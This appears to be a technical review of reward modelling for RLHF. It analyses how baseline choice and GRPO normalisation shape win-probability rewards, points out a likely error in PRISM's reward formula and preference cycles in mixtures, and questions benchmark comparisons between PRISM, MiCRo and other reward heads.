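Suppose two policy responses have means of 1 and 2, and every standard deviation is 1. Against a baseline with a mean of 1.5, their win probabilities are 36% and 64%, a difference of 28 percentage points. Against a baseline with a mean of −4, both are above 99.9% and the difference is 0.02 points. Against a baseline with a mean of 7, both responses are almost certain to lose and the difference is again 0.02 points.

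Fu and colleagues avoid both extremes by having the policy's starting model write the baselines, which they call reference responses. The gap is then close to zero when training begins, where the slope is steepest. They use ten references per prompt by default and average the ten win probabilities, but a single reference gave similar training curves. Leaving out the reference and using logistic(r) as the reward worked much worse. That is unsurprising, because a scalar model's zero point is arbitrary on each prompt, so a nonlinear function of an uncentred score may be steep on one prompt and flat on the next.

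As the policy improves, a baseline from its starting model becomes easy to beat. Fu and colleagues compared their reward model's win probabilities with the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a language model they used as a judge. The two agreed well until the win probability passed about 80%, when the relationship weakened. A policy that nearly always beats its baseline is therefore training in the range where the reward is least reliable.

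Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, recommend a more demanding reference, a good response that the policy can realistically match and that scores in a range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. For helpfulness, they default to the 85th percentile of the starting model's response scores. They sample 64 responses to each training prompt and train two small predictors, one for the mean of the scores and one for their standard deviation. They can then use these predictors to estimate any percentile for a new prompt. For harmlessness, they use stock refusals such as "I can't answer that".

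PRISM takes its baseline responses from HelpSteer3-Principle, a dataset that pairs responses with principles for judging them. These baselines vary in quality. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the baseline for a prompt about how McDonald's and Burger King cheeseburgers differ is labeled as failing on accuracy of information. A policy response with only modest accuracy could beat it. On another prompt, the baseline might be better than anything a three-billion-parameter policy can write.

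The win probability also depends on the baseline's variance. A policy response whose mean reward is 2 higher than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 1, has a 92% win probability if the baseline's standard deviation is also 1, but only 65% if it is 5. A hard-to-judge baseline therefore moves the win probability of every response to that prompt towards 50%.

### What survives GRPO's normalisation

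Zhou and colleagues train their policies with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO turns their rewards into *advantages*, which set the direction and size of each response's update. Fu and colleagues give the formula as

advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

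where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Subtracting a fixed baseline score from a scalar reward doesn't change a GRPO update, because every reward in the group and the group mean fall by the same amount, and the standard deviation stays the same. Doubling every reward has almost no effect either, because the standard deviation also doubles. The baseline can change the update only through a nonlinear function, such as the win probability, or through the variances that enter that function.

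Take a group of four responses that a scalar model scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table shows their advantages, ignoring ε:

| Reward | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, with or without a baseline subtracted | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Win probability, baseline scores 1.5 | −1.32 | −0.51 | 0.51 | 1.32 |
| Win probability, weak baseline scores −4 | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
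| Win probability, strong baseline scores 7 | −0.91 | −0.68 | −0.05 | 1.64 |

With the well-matched baseline, the win probability gives almost the same update as the raw score. With the weak baseline, the four win probabilities all lie between 98.2% and 99.9%, but GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, so the advantages are as large as in any other row. The flattening of the curve therefore only changes how the update is divided among the responses, and doesn't slow training on prompts where the policy is already far ahead. A weak baseline mostly lowers the probability of the worst response, while a strong baseline gives nearly all the increase to the best one. The strong baseline could encourage reward hacking, since the top-scoring response is the most likely to have a score inflated by reward model error.

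PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) doesn't rescale each prompt's rewards separately, so prompts on which every response easily beats the baseline contribute little to the update. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, which is easier when the rewards are bounded. Fu and colleagues found that their reward had a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic, and they see this as support for their view that a stable critic accounts for much of the benefit.

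GRPO can undo the flattening only up to a point. When the Gaussians have standard deviations of 0.3 and the policy's response is ahead of the baseline by about 2.3 or more, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the win probability to exactly 1. If every response in the group is that far ahead, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Variance can change the ranking of responses as well as the spacing between them. Suppose a bold response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, a plain one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the baseline's standard deviation is 1. If the baseline's mean is 0, the plain response beats it 83% of the time and the bold one 65%. If the baseline's mean is 3, the plain response beats it 3% of the time and the bold one 42%. In a group of just these two, GRPO gives the response with the higher reward an advantage of 1 and the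 other an advantage of −1, so changing the baseline reverses the update. This can't happen with a scalar model, because its win probabilities always rank responses in the order of their scores.

### Taking the logarithm

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use the logarithm of the win probability instead of the probability itself:

u = ln logistic(r(A) − r(B))

They derive it from a statement of what training should achieve. Developers usually maximise the expected reward minus γ times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. A known result gives the best possible policy under this objective:

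probability of y ∝ (starting model's probability of y) · exp(u(y) / γ)

Suppose the goal is a policy that matches the starting model's distribution over responses, conditioned on the response beating the reference. By Bayes' rule, each response's probability should be proportional to its starting probability times its win probability. With γ = 1, exp(u) must equal the win probability, so u must be the logarithm of that probability.

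The choice matters most for poor responses. The table shows how much more the best policy would favour the better of two responses, relative to the starting model, with γ = 1:

| Win probabilities of the two responses | Raw score | Logarithm of win probability | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 11 times | 10 times | 1.09 times |
| 99% and 99.9% | 10 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

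The raw score rewards the two improvements almost equally, although a reward model can hardly distinguish a response with a 99% win probability from one with 99.9%. The logarithm of the win probability adds very little reward for the improvement at the top but keeps a strong incentive to fix bad responses. The win probability itself gives little weight to either improvement.

This also changes the effect of a strong baseline under GRPO. Far below the reference, the logarithm is almost a straight line, so the four responses in the earlier group would get nearly the same advantages as with raw scores, without the extra push towards the single best response. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also wanted training to concentrate on the prompts where the policy does badly, but GRPO rescales each prompt separately, which removes much of that effect.

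The same formula works for PRISM with the mixture's win probability in place of the logistic function. Another option is to add the logarithms of the experts' separate win probabilities. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues show that such a sum rewards responses for being good on every property at once, provided that judgements of the properties are independent given the prompt and response. In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw scores makes the responses equal, but adding the logarithms favours the first, which is 1.8 times as likely to beat the references on both properties. The choice between the sum and the mixture depends on what the experts represent. The sum suits a user who wants an answer that is both accurate and kind, while the mixture is better when the user wants one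 of two things and the router can't identify which.

### PRISM's two reward formulas

The appendix to the PRISM paper gives a different formula for PRISM-MoG:

R = ⟨μ_A − μ_B, Σ_A⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B)⟩ / √(trace(Σ_A) + trace(Σ_B))

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean vectors for the policy's response and the baseline, and Σ_A and Σ_B are their covariance matrices. The angle brackets denote an inner product, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Zhou and colleagues then limit the result with c · tanh(R / c), which levels off at c.

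With one expert, the formula reduces to the squared mean gap divided by A's variance, then divided by the standard deviation of the score difference, which is not a win probability. Squaring removes the sign, so a response gets the same reward for scoring 2 below the baseline as for scoring 2 above it. The table assumes the baseline's standard deviation is 1. The paper doesn't give a value for c, so the fourth column uses c = 3 as an illustration.

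| Mean gap | Policy response's s.d. | Appendix formula, R | After the cap, c = 3 | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 2.83 | 2.21 | 92% |
| −2 | 1 | 2.83 | 2.21 | 8% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 0.3 | 42.6 | 3.00 | 3% |

The cap can't restore the sign, because R is never negative. The formula gives the lowest reward to a response that matches the baseline exactly, and one of the highest to a response with a high predicted probability of being worse than the baseline. If a GRPO group contained some responses better than the baseline and some worse, the update could favour the worst of them.

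Another odd property of the formula is that doubling every mean and standard deviation halves R but leaves the win probability unchanged. The formula also omits the router's weights, although Zhou and colleagues say that PRISM-Uniform differs from PRISM-MoG by leaving them out. If each entry of the mean vectors belongs to one expert, the formula has the advantage of comparing each expert's score for A with the same expert's score for B. Adding a constant to all of one expert's means then doesn't change R, whereas it can change the cross-expert win probability.

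The simplest explanation is a mistake in the printed formula. Without the square and the matrix inverse, the one-expert version would be Δ / s, which is 1.41 for a gap of +2 and −1.41 for a gap of −2, and it ranks responses exactly as the Gaussian win probability does. The printed formula could still train a policy well if nearly every response scored above the baseline, since a larger squared gap would then mean a better response. Policies trained with PRISM-MoG did improve, so either their responses were mostly above the baseline or the experiments used a different formula. The reward function in PRISM's published code should show which formula produced the results. Until that is checked, any explanation of those results that depends on the exact reward remains uncertain.

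### Preferences that go round in a circle

A mixture can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose three equally weighted experts give three responses these means, with every standard deviation at 0.3:

| Expert | A | B | C | Expert's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | |

Under the cross-expert likelihood, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 55% of the time. If each expert's score for A is paired with each expert's score for B, A's score is higher in five of the nine pairs, and the count is the same for the other two comparisons. The numbers match a well-known set of dice in which each die tends to beat the next.

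Preferences can't form a cycle if each response has a single Gaussian. The preference probability Φ(Δ / s) is above one half exactly when the first response has the higher mean, whatever the variances are, so preferences follow the order of the means. Scalar scores also rule out cycles.

The same-expert likelihood produces a stronger cycle, with each response beating the next about 66% of the time. Two of the three experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The cross-expert cycle is less robust. Subtracting 2 from all of expert 1's means, 5 from expert 2's and 8 from expert 3's doesn't change any expert's preferences, but it gives each response the means −1, 0 and 1 in some order. The three distributions are then identical, so every cross-expert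 comparison is exactly 50%.

With a fixed baseline, a cycle doesn't show up in the rewards, because each response gets a single number and numbers can be ranked. But the ranking depends on the baseline. Of the three responses, C gets the highest reward against A, B against C, and A against B. A developer who replaces the baseline with the policy's latest best response after each round of training could go from A to C to B and back to A. Each round would show a win rate above 50% over the previous baseline, with no progress overall.

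*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) deals with cycles by changing the goal to finding a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium is to write A, B and C about a third of the time each. The reward is still a win probability, but the opponent changes during training. One version of the method, Nash-MD, draws the opponent's response from a blend of the starting policy and the current one. Another, Nash-EMA, draws it from a policy whose weights are a running average of the current policy's past weights.

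They argue that this goal can represent diverse preferences better than a scalar reward. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Each type firmly prefers one response to another and is otherwise indifferent, and these preferences form a cycle. If the types are almost equally common, the equilibrium policy produces each response about a third of the time. A scalar model gives one response a slightly higher score, and a policy that maximises this score produces only that response. A tiny change in the shares of the types can switch this policy entirely to another response, but it shifts the equilibrium only slightly.

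A policy can also have a higher average score than another but beat the baseline less often, even when Bradley-Terry fits the preferences perfectly. Suppose one policy always scores 1 point above the baseline, which gives it a 73% win rate. Another scores 6 points above the baseline half the time and 2 points below it the other half. Its average lead is 2 points, but its win rate is 56%. Munos and colleagues see the possibility of such conflicts as a reason to train on preferences directly.

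PRISM could supply the preference probabilities for this method, since it can compare any two responses. However, it scores each response separately, while the model that Munos and colleagues use takes both responses as input together and can account for how they relate, for example when one corrects an error in the other. A moving opponent also requires more computation than a fixed baseline, because the system has to generate and score new opponent responses throughout training. It can score a fixed baseline once and store the result.

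### Rewards that lower uncertain scores

The weighted mean of the experts, used in PRISM-Weight, is the simplest reward and ignores variance. Under GRPO, it has one advantage over the cross-expert win probability. If one expert's means are all too high by 3 on a given prompt, every response to that prompt gains 3 times that expert's weight, and GRPO removes this shared offset.

Developers who want the policy to avoid uncertain responses can subtract a penalty for spread. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a penalty from a worst-case argument. They imagine an adversary who can replace the reward model's distribution with a less favourable one but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The expected reward under the adversary's best choice, plus the price the adversary pays, is

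effective reward = −β · ln E[ exp(−r / β) ]

where E is the average over the reward model's distribution. For a single Gaussian this is exactly μ − σ² / (2β). As β grows, the adversary can change less and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest possible score. For an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models, that limit is the lowest score any of them gives. The formula therefore connects several rules that developers had chosen by trial and error, including the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

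Hahami and colleagues mention mixtures of Gaussians as an extension. The formula for one follows directly, because the average of exp(−r / β) over a mixture is the weighted sum of the averages for its experts:

effective reward = −β · ln Σₖ πₖ · exp( −μₖ / β + σₖ² / (2β²) )

In the earlier two-expert example, where expert 1 (weight 0.7) prefers A and expert 2 (weight 0.3) prefers B, the weighted means are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. With β = 1, the effective rewards are −0.49 for A and 0.03 for B, so B now ranks clearly above A. Treating each mixture as one Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give −0.26 for A and −0.04 for B, which understates A's downside if expert 2 is right.

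This result depends on each expert's arbitrary zero point. Adding 2 to both of expert 2's means changes the effective rewards to 0.75 for A and 0.20 for B, which reverses the ranking even though each expert's gap between A and B is unchanged. The developer can fix this by subtracting each expert's mean for the baseline response before applying the formula, which cancels any constant added to that expert's means. Here the baseline is useful even under GRPO, because it is subtracted inside a nonlinear function.

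| Reward for a mixture | Effect of the baseline under GRPO | Effect of an expert's zero point under GRPO | Effect of more spread within experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | None | None | None |
| Mean minus a multiple of total variance | None | Can change the ranking | Lowers the reward |
| Effective reward, no baseline | None | Can change the ranking | Lowers the reward |
| Effective reward, each expert centred on the baseline | Can change the ranking | None | Lowers the reward |
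| Same-expert win probability | Can change the ranking | None | Moves each comparison towards 50% |
| Cross-expert win probability | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking | Moves each comparison towards 50% |

The size of the penalty needs as much care as its form. Hahami and colleagues propose using the same β for the adversary as for the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model, so that developers have one fewer setting to tune. That coefficient can be very small. Fu and colleagues use 0.005. With that value, the deduction for a single Gaussian would be 9 points at a standard deviation of 0.3 and 100 points at 1. Gaps of a few points between the means would then have little effect. Hahami and colleagues allow for a separate multiplier, and a developer using PRISM would almost certainly need one.

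The mathematics can justify either lowering or raising the reward for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version from a Bayesian argument, and for a single Gaussian it adds σ² / (2β) instead of subtracting it. They prefer the pessimistic version as a defence against reward hacking, but stress that it helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. PRISM learns its variance from preference labels, so the variance may be high because people disagree about a response. A penalty would then steer the policy away from dark jokes and other contested responses, even if the reward model had accurately learned people's preferences about them.

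Zhou and colleagues also suggest, as future work, leaving the reward unchanged and giving uncertain responses less weight in the update. Halving the weight, for example, would shrink an advantage of 1.5 to 0.75 and one of −1.5 to −0.75. The policy would learn less from uncertain responses, without a built-in incentive to produce or avoid them.

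## Accuracy on held-out and unfamiliar comparisons

A reward built from PRISM's distribution can guide a policy well only if PRISM usually ranks the better response higher. Zhou and colleagues test this on preference pairs that were not in the training data. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's ranking matches the label, so guessing gives about 50%. PRISM has the highest average on all four main tests. But much of its lead over the scalar head comes from differences in training data, and on two of the tests its lead over MiCRo is small enough to be noise.

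### The four tests

HelpSteer2 contains responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues build both their training and test pairs from the ratings for one attribute at a time. On a verbosity pair, the correct choice is therefore the longer, more detailed response, even when most users would prefer the shorter one. The test measures how well a model applies a particular standard, rather than how well it picks the better response overall.

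RPR, in which the preferred response depends on a written criterion, has 699 test pairs in nine categories, including clarity, scientific rigour and humour.

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Chat-Hard contains trick instructions and bad answers that look good at first glance. Zhou and colleagues count RewardBench as unfamiliar because its pairs don't come from the datasets used to train the heads, but the frozen backbone's earlier training might still have included similar pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which introduces the ordered-grade model OPRM, also gives averages without RewardBench because of the benchmark's "known data contamination issues".

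RM-Bench, the other unfamiliar test, has 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad responses that differ in length and formatting. Comparing every good response with every bad one gives nine pairs per prompt. The good response has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, the same style in the normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in the hard pairs. A model that gives higher scores to longer, more heavily formatted responses will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

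These are the averages that Zhou and colleagues state for a backbone of three billion parameters:

| Test | Scalar head | MiCRo | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| RewardBench | 89.9% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| RM-Bench | 68.6% | 70.8% | 72.9% |

### Gains on tricky pairs and losses on some attributes

On RewardBench, most of PRISM's lead over the scalar head comes from Chat-Hard, where PRISM scores 82.7% and the scalar head 73.5%, a difference of 42 correct answers out of 456. PRISM gains only 13 more across the 2,529 pairs in the other three sections. MiCRo scores 75.4% on Chat-Hard.

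A nine-point gain on 456 pairs is too large to attribute to the chance selection of test pairs, but differences in training could explain part of it. Shen and colleagues trained their own scalar head on the same backbone and got 69.3% on Chat-Hard, four points below Zhou and colleagues' scalar head. Shen and colleagues used HelpSteer2 and a safety dataset, while Zhou and colleagues don't say which training data produced their RewardBench results. If different data or settings can change a scalar head's score by four points, a comparison between two kinds of head needs the same data and settings for both.

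On RM-Bench, PRISM's gain over the scalar head is largest on the hard pairs, in which the bad response is longer and better formatted than the good one. Accuracy on these pairs rises from 43.2% to 49.9%, which is still about chance. MiCRo reaches 49.1%, so nearly all of the improvement is possible without Gaussians.

On HelpSteer2, PRISM is also less accurate than the scalar head on helpfulness (77.2% against 78.4%) and complexity (74.8% against 79.1%). MiCRo is more accurate than PRISM on both, with 83.2% and 76.3%. PRISM is the most accurate of the three on correctness, with 77.8% against 71.4% for MiCRo and 66.9% for the scalar head. On these figures, a developer who cares mainly about general helpfulness would choose MiCRo.

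### Copied baselines and different test sets

Zhou and colleagues say they evaluated the HelpSteer2 and RPR baselines, but the results, including those for the scalar head and MiCRo itself, match the MiCRo paper's to the fourth decimal place, apart from one rounding difference. Reusing published results is common, but the comparison is valid only when the new model is evaluated on the same test and the averages are calculated the same way. Neither seems to be true here.

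The mismatch on HelpSteer2 is visible in the reported percentages, because a small test can produce only certain values. The scalar head's 78.38% on helpfulness is 145 correct out of 185. Shen and colleagues list 873 test pairs for that attribute, but no whole number of correct answers out of 873 gives 78.38%. PRISM's 77.21% is 674 out of 873 and can't come from 185 pairs. The other four attributes follow the same pattern. Across all five, the baselines' figures fit a test of 800 pairs in total, and PRISM's fit one of 3,820.

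The reported difference between PRISM's and MiCRo's averages on HelpSteer2 is 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points if both tests are random samples from the same source. So this result gives almost no reason to think PRISM is more accurate than MiCRo.

PRISM's stated averages also don't match its per-attribute accuracies. Its five HelpSteer2 accuracies average 78.9%, not 79.1%, and its nine RPR accuracies average 83.8%, not 83.2%. Weighting each attribute by its number of pairs reproduces the stated RPR average but gives 79.01% on HelpSteer2, so the printed 79.10% may have two digits swapped. The averages copied from the MiCRo paper weight every attribute equally. PRISM leads MiCRo on RPR by 1.6 points when both systems' averages use equal weights, and by 0.9 when weighted by pairs.

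The RewardBench averages are also weighted by pairs, which gives nearly half the weight to Reasoning. Weighting the four sections equally gives 88.3% for the scalar head, 88.7% for MiCRo and 91.0% for PRISM. This favours PRISM because Chat-Hard then counts for more. The order of the three systems doesn't change on any test, but a lead of about a point can grow or shrink by half depending on the averaging method.

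Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. With 699 test pairs, an accuracy of 83% has a standard error of 1.4 points from the choice of pairs alone, and training adds more variation. Shen and colleagues trained MiCRo's router five times on different random samples of context-labelled pairs, and the standard deviation between runs was 3.1 points for creativity and 4.2 points for storytelling. They also report two RPR averages for what seems to be the same setting, 82.2% in their main results and over 84.1% in their discussion of how many labels the router needs. PRISM's average falls between the two, whichever way it is calculated.

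### Why the scalar head does so badly on RPR

PRISM's 17-point lead over the scalar head on RPR is by far the largest in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues list the supervision for PRISM and MiCRo as "Binary + Context" and for the scalar head as "Binary". The two mixtures, unlike the scalar head, therefore trained on some pairs that included the criterion. This would give any model a large advantage on RPR, where the criterion decides the answer.

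Shen and colleagues also tested a scalar head that had trained on Preference-700K, the large collection of ordinary preference pairs. It had no labels tied to RPR's criteria either. The table sets it beside the scalar head from the main comparison:

| RPR attribute | Scalar head, RPR labels | Scalar head, Preference-700K | MiCRo | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 47% | 87% | 92% | 96% |
| Scientific rigour | 33% | 93% | 81% | 92% |
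| Factual accuracy | 42% | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| Teaching | 65% | 81% | 79% | 84% |
| Creativity | 68% | 68% | 63% | 65% |
| User-friendliness | 80% | 61% | 87% | 69% |
| Storytelling | 84% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Linguistic creativity | 87% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Humour | 88% | 94% | 91% | 89% |
| Average, equal weights | 65.9% | 80.0% | 82.2% | 83.8% |

Changing the training data raises the scalar head's average by 14 points without adding a mixture, router or variance. PRISM still leads by less than four points, but the scalar head trained on Preference-700K beats it on scientific rigour, creativity and humour.

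The first column shows the scalar head from the main comparison. Its accuracy is below 50% on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy, and these three attributes account for PRISM's entire lead. On the other six, the scalar head averages 78.5% and PRISM 78.4%. The scalar head trained on RPR pairs whose labels followed many different criteria, and it ended up favouring the creative response over the accurate one. The large gap on RPR therefore mostly reflects how much contradictory labels can damage a scalar head. A mixture does seem to avoid this weakness, but a developer can also avoid it by training on ordinary preference data or by including the criterion with each training pair.

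The 80.0% result also shows that a model doesn't need a router to use context. Shen and colleagues add the criterion to the test prompts, so the backbone processes it together with the response. A head whose scores didn't depend on the criterion would get about 50% on pairs whose preference reverses. The backbone's vector must therefore contain information about how well a response meets a stated criterion, and a single set of weights can extract much of it. The PRISM paper lacks a control in which a scalar head is trained on the same context-labelled pairs as the router.

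Results for another baseline, the *static mixture*, don't clearly show whether mixing helps without context. This baseline combines a set of scalar heads using the same weights for every prompt, and it scores 78.4% on RPR, well above the scalar head's 65.9%. However, Shen and colleagues report the same nine attribute accuracies in another table for a static mixture trained on HelpSteer2, so one of the two tables is probably mislabeled. If the 78.4% belongs to the model trained on HelpSteer2, that model was not trained on the contradictory RPR labels and should be compared with the scalar head also trained on HelpSteer2, which scores 77.5%. With an eight-billion-parameter backbone, the static mixture scores 60.6% on RPR, slightly below the scalar head's 62.2%.

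### The comparison with MiCRo

MiCRo is a fairer opponent because it also has several experts and some context labels. If PRISM differed from MiCRo only in giving each expert a standard deviation, even a small lead would be evidence for Gaussian experts. The two systems differ in several other ways:

| | PRISM | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 | 10 on RPR, 5 on HelpSteer2 |
| Router | One linear layer | A layer of 128 units |
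| Router training | Cross-expert likelihood, second stage only | Same-expert likelihood, then the Hedge algorithm |
| Context-labelled pairs | Number not stated | 50 per attribute |
| Each expert's output | Mean and standard deviation | One score |

Any of these could account for a lead of about a point, and the number of context-labelled pairs is a particularly likely cause. When Shen and colleagues raised it from 50 to 150 per attribute, MiCRo's accuracy rose to 66.7% on creativity, 80.3% on storytelling and 88.1% on linguistic creativity, all above PRISM's figures. They report this test for only three attributes, so it doesn't show that MiCRo would win overall, but it does show that extra labels can matter as much as the whole stated lead. The MiCRo figures on HelpSteer2 and RPR come from the earlier paper, so Zhou and colleagues' statement that the two systems trained on the same data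 can be true only if PRISM's router used the same 50 pairs per attribute.

HyRe gets 89.7% on RPR with MiCRo's experts, a result that Zhou and colleagues left out of their main tables. The HyRe result they include, 68.2%, uses a different set of heads. HyRe uses labels from the test task, so its 89.7% can't be fairly compared with PRISM's 83.8%, but it does show that scalar experts are not what limits MiCRo's accuracy.

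PRISM's test of different numbers of experts doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussians either. The versions with 4, 8 and 12 experts all beat the one-expert version, which is the ordinary scalar head. Going from one expert to four therefore adds experts, a router, context labels and standard deviations all at once. The improvement could come entirely from the router and its labels.

Two further runs would separate these causes. One is a single Gaussian expert, which has a standard deviation but no router. The other is PRISM with all eight experts' standard deviations fixed at the same value, which would make each expert a scalar Bradley-Terry head with rescaled scores and could leave the rest of PRISM unchanged. If accuracy didn't fall in this second run, the learned standard deviations would not be improving PRISM's rankings. Because the backbone is frozen, both runs would need little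 enough compute to repeat with several random seeds.

In tests of single Gaussians by Fang and colleagues, a variance head trained on pairs alone did slightly worse than a scalar head in three cases out of four. A mixture could still benefit from variance even if a single Gaussian doesn't, for instance if variance helps the experts specialise, but no published accuracy figure for PRISM tests this.

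### Other backbones

Zhou and colleagues repeat the RPR and HelpSteer tests with a larger backbone from the same family as the first, and with a three-billion-parameter backbone from a different family, Skywork-Reward-V2. They also include ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter model that predicts scores for fixed attributes and combines them into one number. It was trained on more than 500,000 detailed labels.

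| Model | RPR | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, 8B | 62.2% | 74.7% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 84.0% | 71.1% |
| MiCRo, 8B | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| PRISM, 8B | 85.0% | 77.8% |
| PRISM, Skywork 3B | 81.7% | 75.5% |

PRISM's reported lead over MiCRo on RPR is 0.6 points. The lead is 1.0 points if each attribute counts equally and 0.3 if attributes are weighted by their number of pairs. MiCRo's average has a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five runs, so the two are about equal in practice. ArmoRM is close behind, even though it wasn't trained on RPR's criteria, as MiCRo and PRISM were. The MiCRo and PRISM papers name slightly different backbones, GRM-Llama3-8B and GRM-LLaMA3.1-8B respectively, but this could be a typo.

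The HelpSteer column mixes results from at least two datasets. Zhou and colleagues call the test HelpSteer3, while Shen and colleagues call it HelpSteer, the name of the oldest of the three HelpSteer datasets. The decimals in the scores for the scalar head and MiCRo are consistent with a test of 220 pairs per attribute. PRISM's are consistent with the larger HelpSteer2 test from the main comparison, and ArmoRM's scores are identical to its scores on the smaller HelpSteer2 test. PRISM and MiCRo were therefore scored on different questions, so PRISM's apparent 2.2-point lead is not evidence that it is more accurate.

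Comparing PRISM's results across backbones is safer, because they seem to come from the same test. Replacing the original three-billion-parameter backbone with the Skywork one lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on RPR and about 3.6 points on HelpSteer2. The larger backbone raises accuracy by 1.8 points on RPR but lowers it by more than a point on HelpSteer2. These changes are at least as large as PRISM's lead over MiCRo, so the choice of frozen backbone matters at least as much as the difference between these two heads.

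Neither paper tests the most obvious alternative, keeping the backbone's original reward head. Shen and colleagues chose the three-billion-parameter backbone because they considered it the best open reward model of its size. Its developers trained the vectors and the scalar head together, but both papers discard that head. The "scalar head" in their tables is a new one, trained on different data with the backbone frozen, and it may be less accurate than the original. PRISM's gains on RewardBench and RM-Bench are relative to this new head. Running the original head on the same pairs would show whether PRISM improves on the reward model it started from.

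### The diffusion head and its matched comparison

Wang and colleagues make this kind of comparison possible for their diffusion reward model, which generates samples from a reward distribution. They average six scores from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks are RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The other three test agreement with human preferences, recognition of correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and code, and judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

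| Model | Head | Shares the diffusion model's encoder and data? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Attribute scores combined into one | Both, according to Wang and colleagues | 62.3 |
| QRM, 8B | Quantiles | Data, but the name indicates a different backbone | 64.1 |
| FsfairX | Scalar | Encoder only | 64.3 |
| URM | Single Gaussian | Neither established | 66.1 |
| Diffusion model | Samples from a distribution | – | 66.2 |
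| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | Neither | 76.9 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the diffusion model's improvement over ArmoRM and QRM must come from its reward head, because all three models share data and backbone. This is plausible for ArmoRM. But QRM's full name includes Llama 3.1, while the diffusion model's encoder comes from Llama 3, so the improvement over QRM can't be credited to the head alone.

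The most informative comparison is with FsfairX, because the diffusion model uses it as its frozen encoder, with the scalar head removed. With that head, FsfairX scores 64.3, two points higher than ArmoRM. The diffusion model's lead over FsfairX is therefore 1.9 points, about half its lead over ArmoRM. The training data differ, so the 1.9 points could come from the new data, the new head or both.

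Even that 1.9-point advantage may be overstated. The diffusion model's largest advantage is on RMB, a helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark, where it scores 78.0 against 64.6 for ArmoRM and 70.2 for FsfairX. Wang and colleagues label the RMB column as pairwise accuracy, but RMB also has a harder part in which the model must pick the best of several responses. The OPRM paper lists the same RMB scores for ArmoRM, GPT-4o and several other models, and describes the benchmark as combining both parts. The baselines' scores therefore seem to cover both parts, while the diffusion model's score seems to cover only the easier one.

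Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues give their model's accuracy on each part. It gets 80.8% and 74.0% on the pairwise tests, and 65.7% and 61.2% on the best-of-several tests. The four scores average 70.4%. If that figure replaced 78.0, the diffusion model's overall average would fall to about 65.0. That is still 2.6 points above ArmoRM, but only 0.7 above FsfairX and below URM's single Gaussian. On RewardBench 2, ArmoRM scores slightly higher than the diffusion model, at 66.5 against 65.6.

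There is little evidence that the shape of the distribution improves the ranking. When Wang and colleagues ranked responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations rather than by the mean alone, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.38 points in nine tests. Drawing too few samples also lowers accuracy. With one sample per response, the main version of the model scores 56.5% on RewardBench 2, nine points less than with 32. A mixture of Gaussians avoids this problem because its mean has an exact formula.

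### OPRM and Bradley-Terry on the same backbone

OPRM, which gives each response a probability for every grade from 1 to 9, was tested in better-controlled comparisons. Its developers trained it on 130,000 preference pairs with Qwen2.5 backbones of four sizes. The 32-billion-parameter version averages 68.5 on the three benchmarks other than RewardBench, compared with 66.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, the best earlier model in their comparison.

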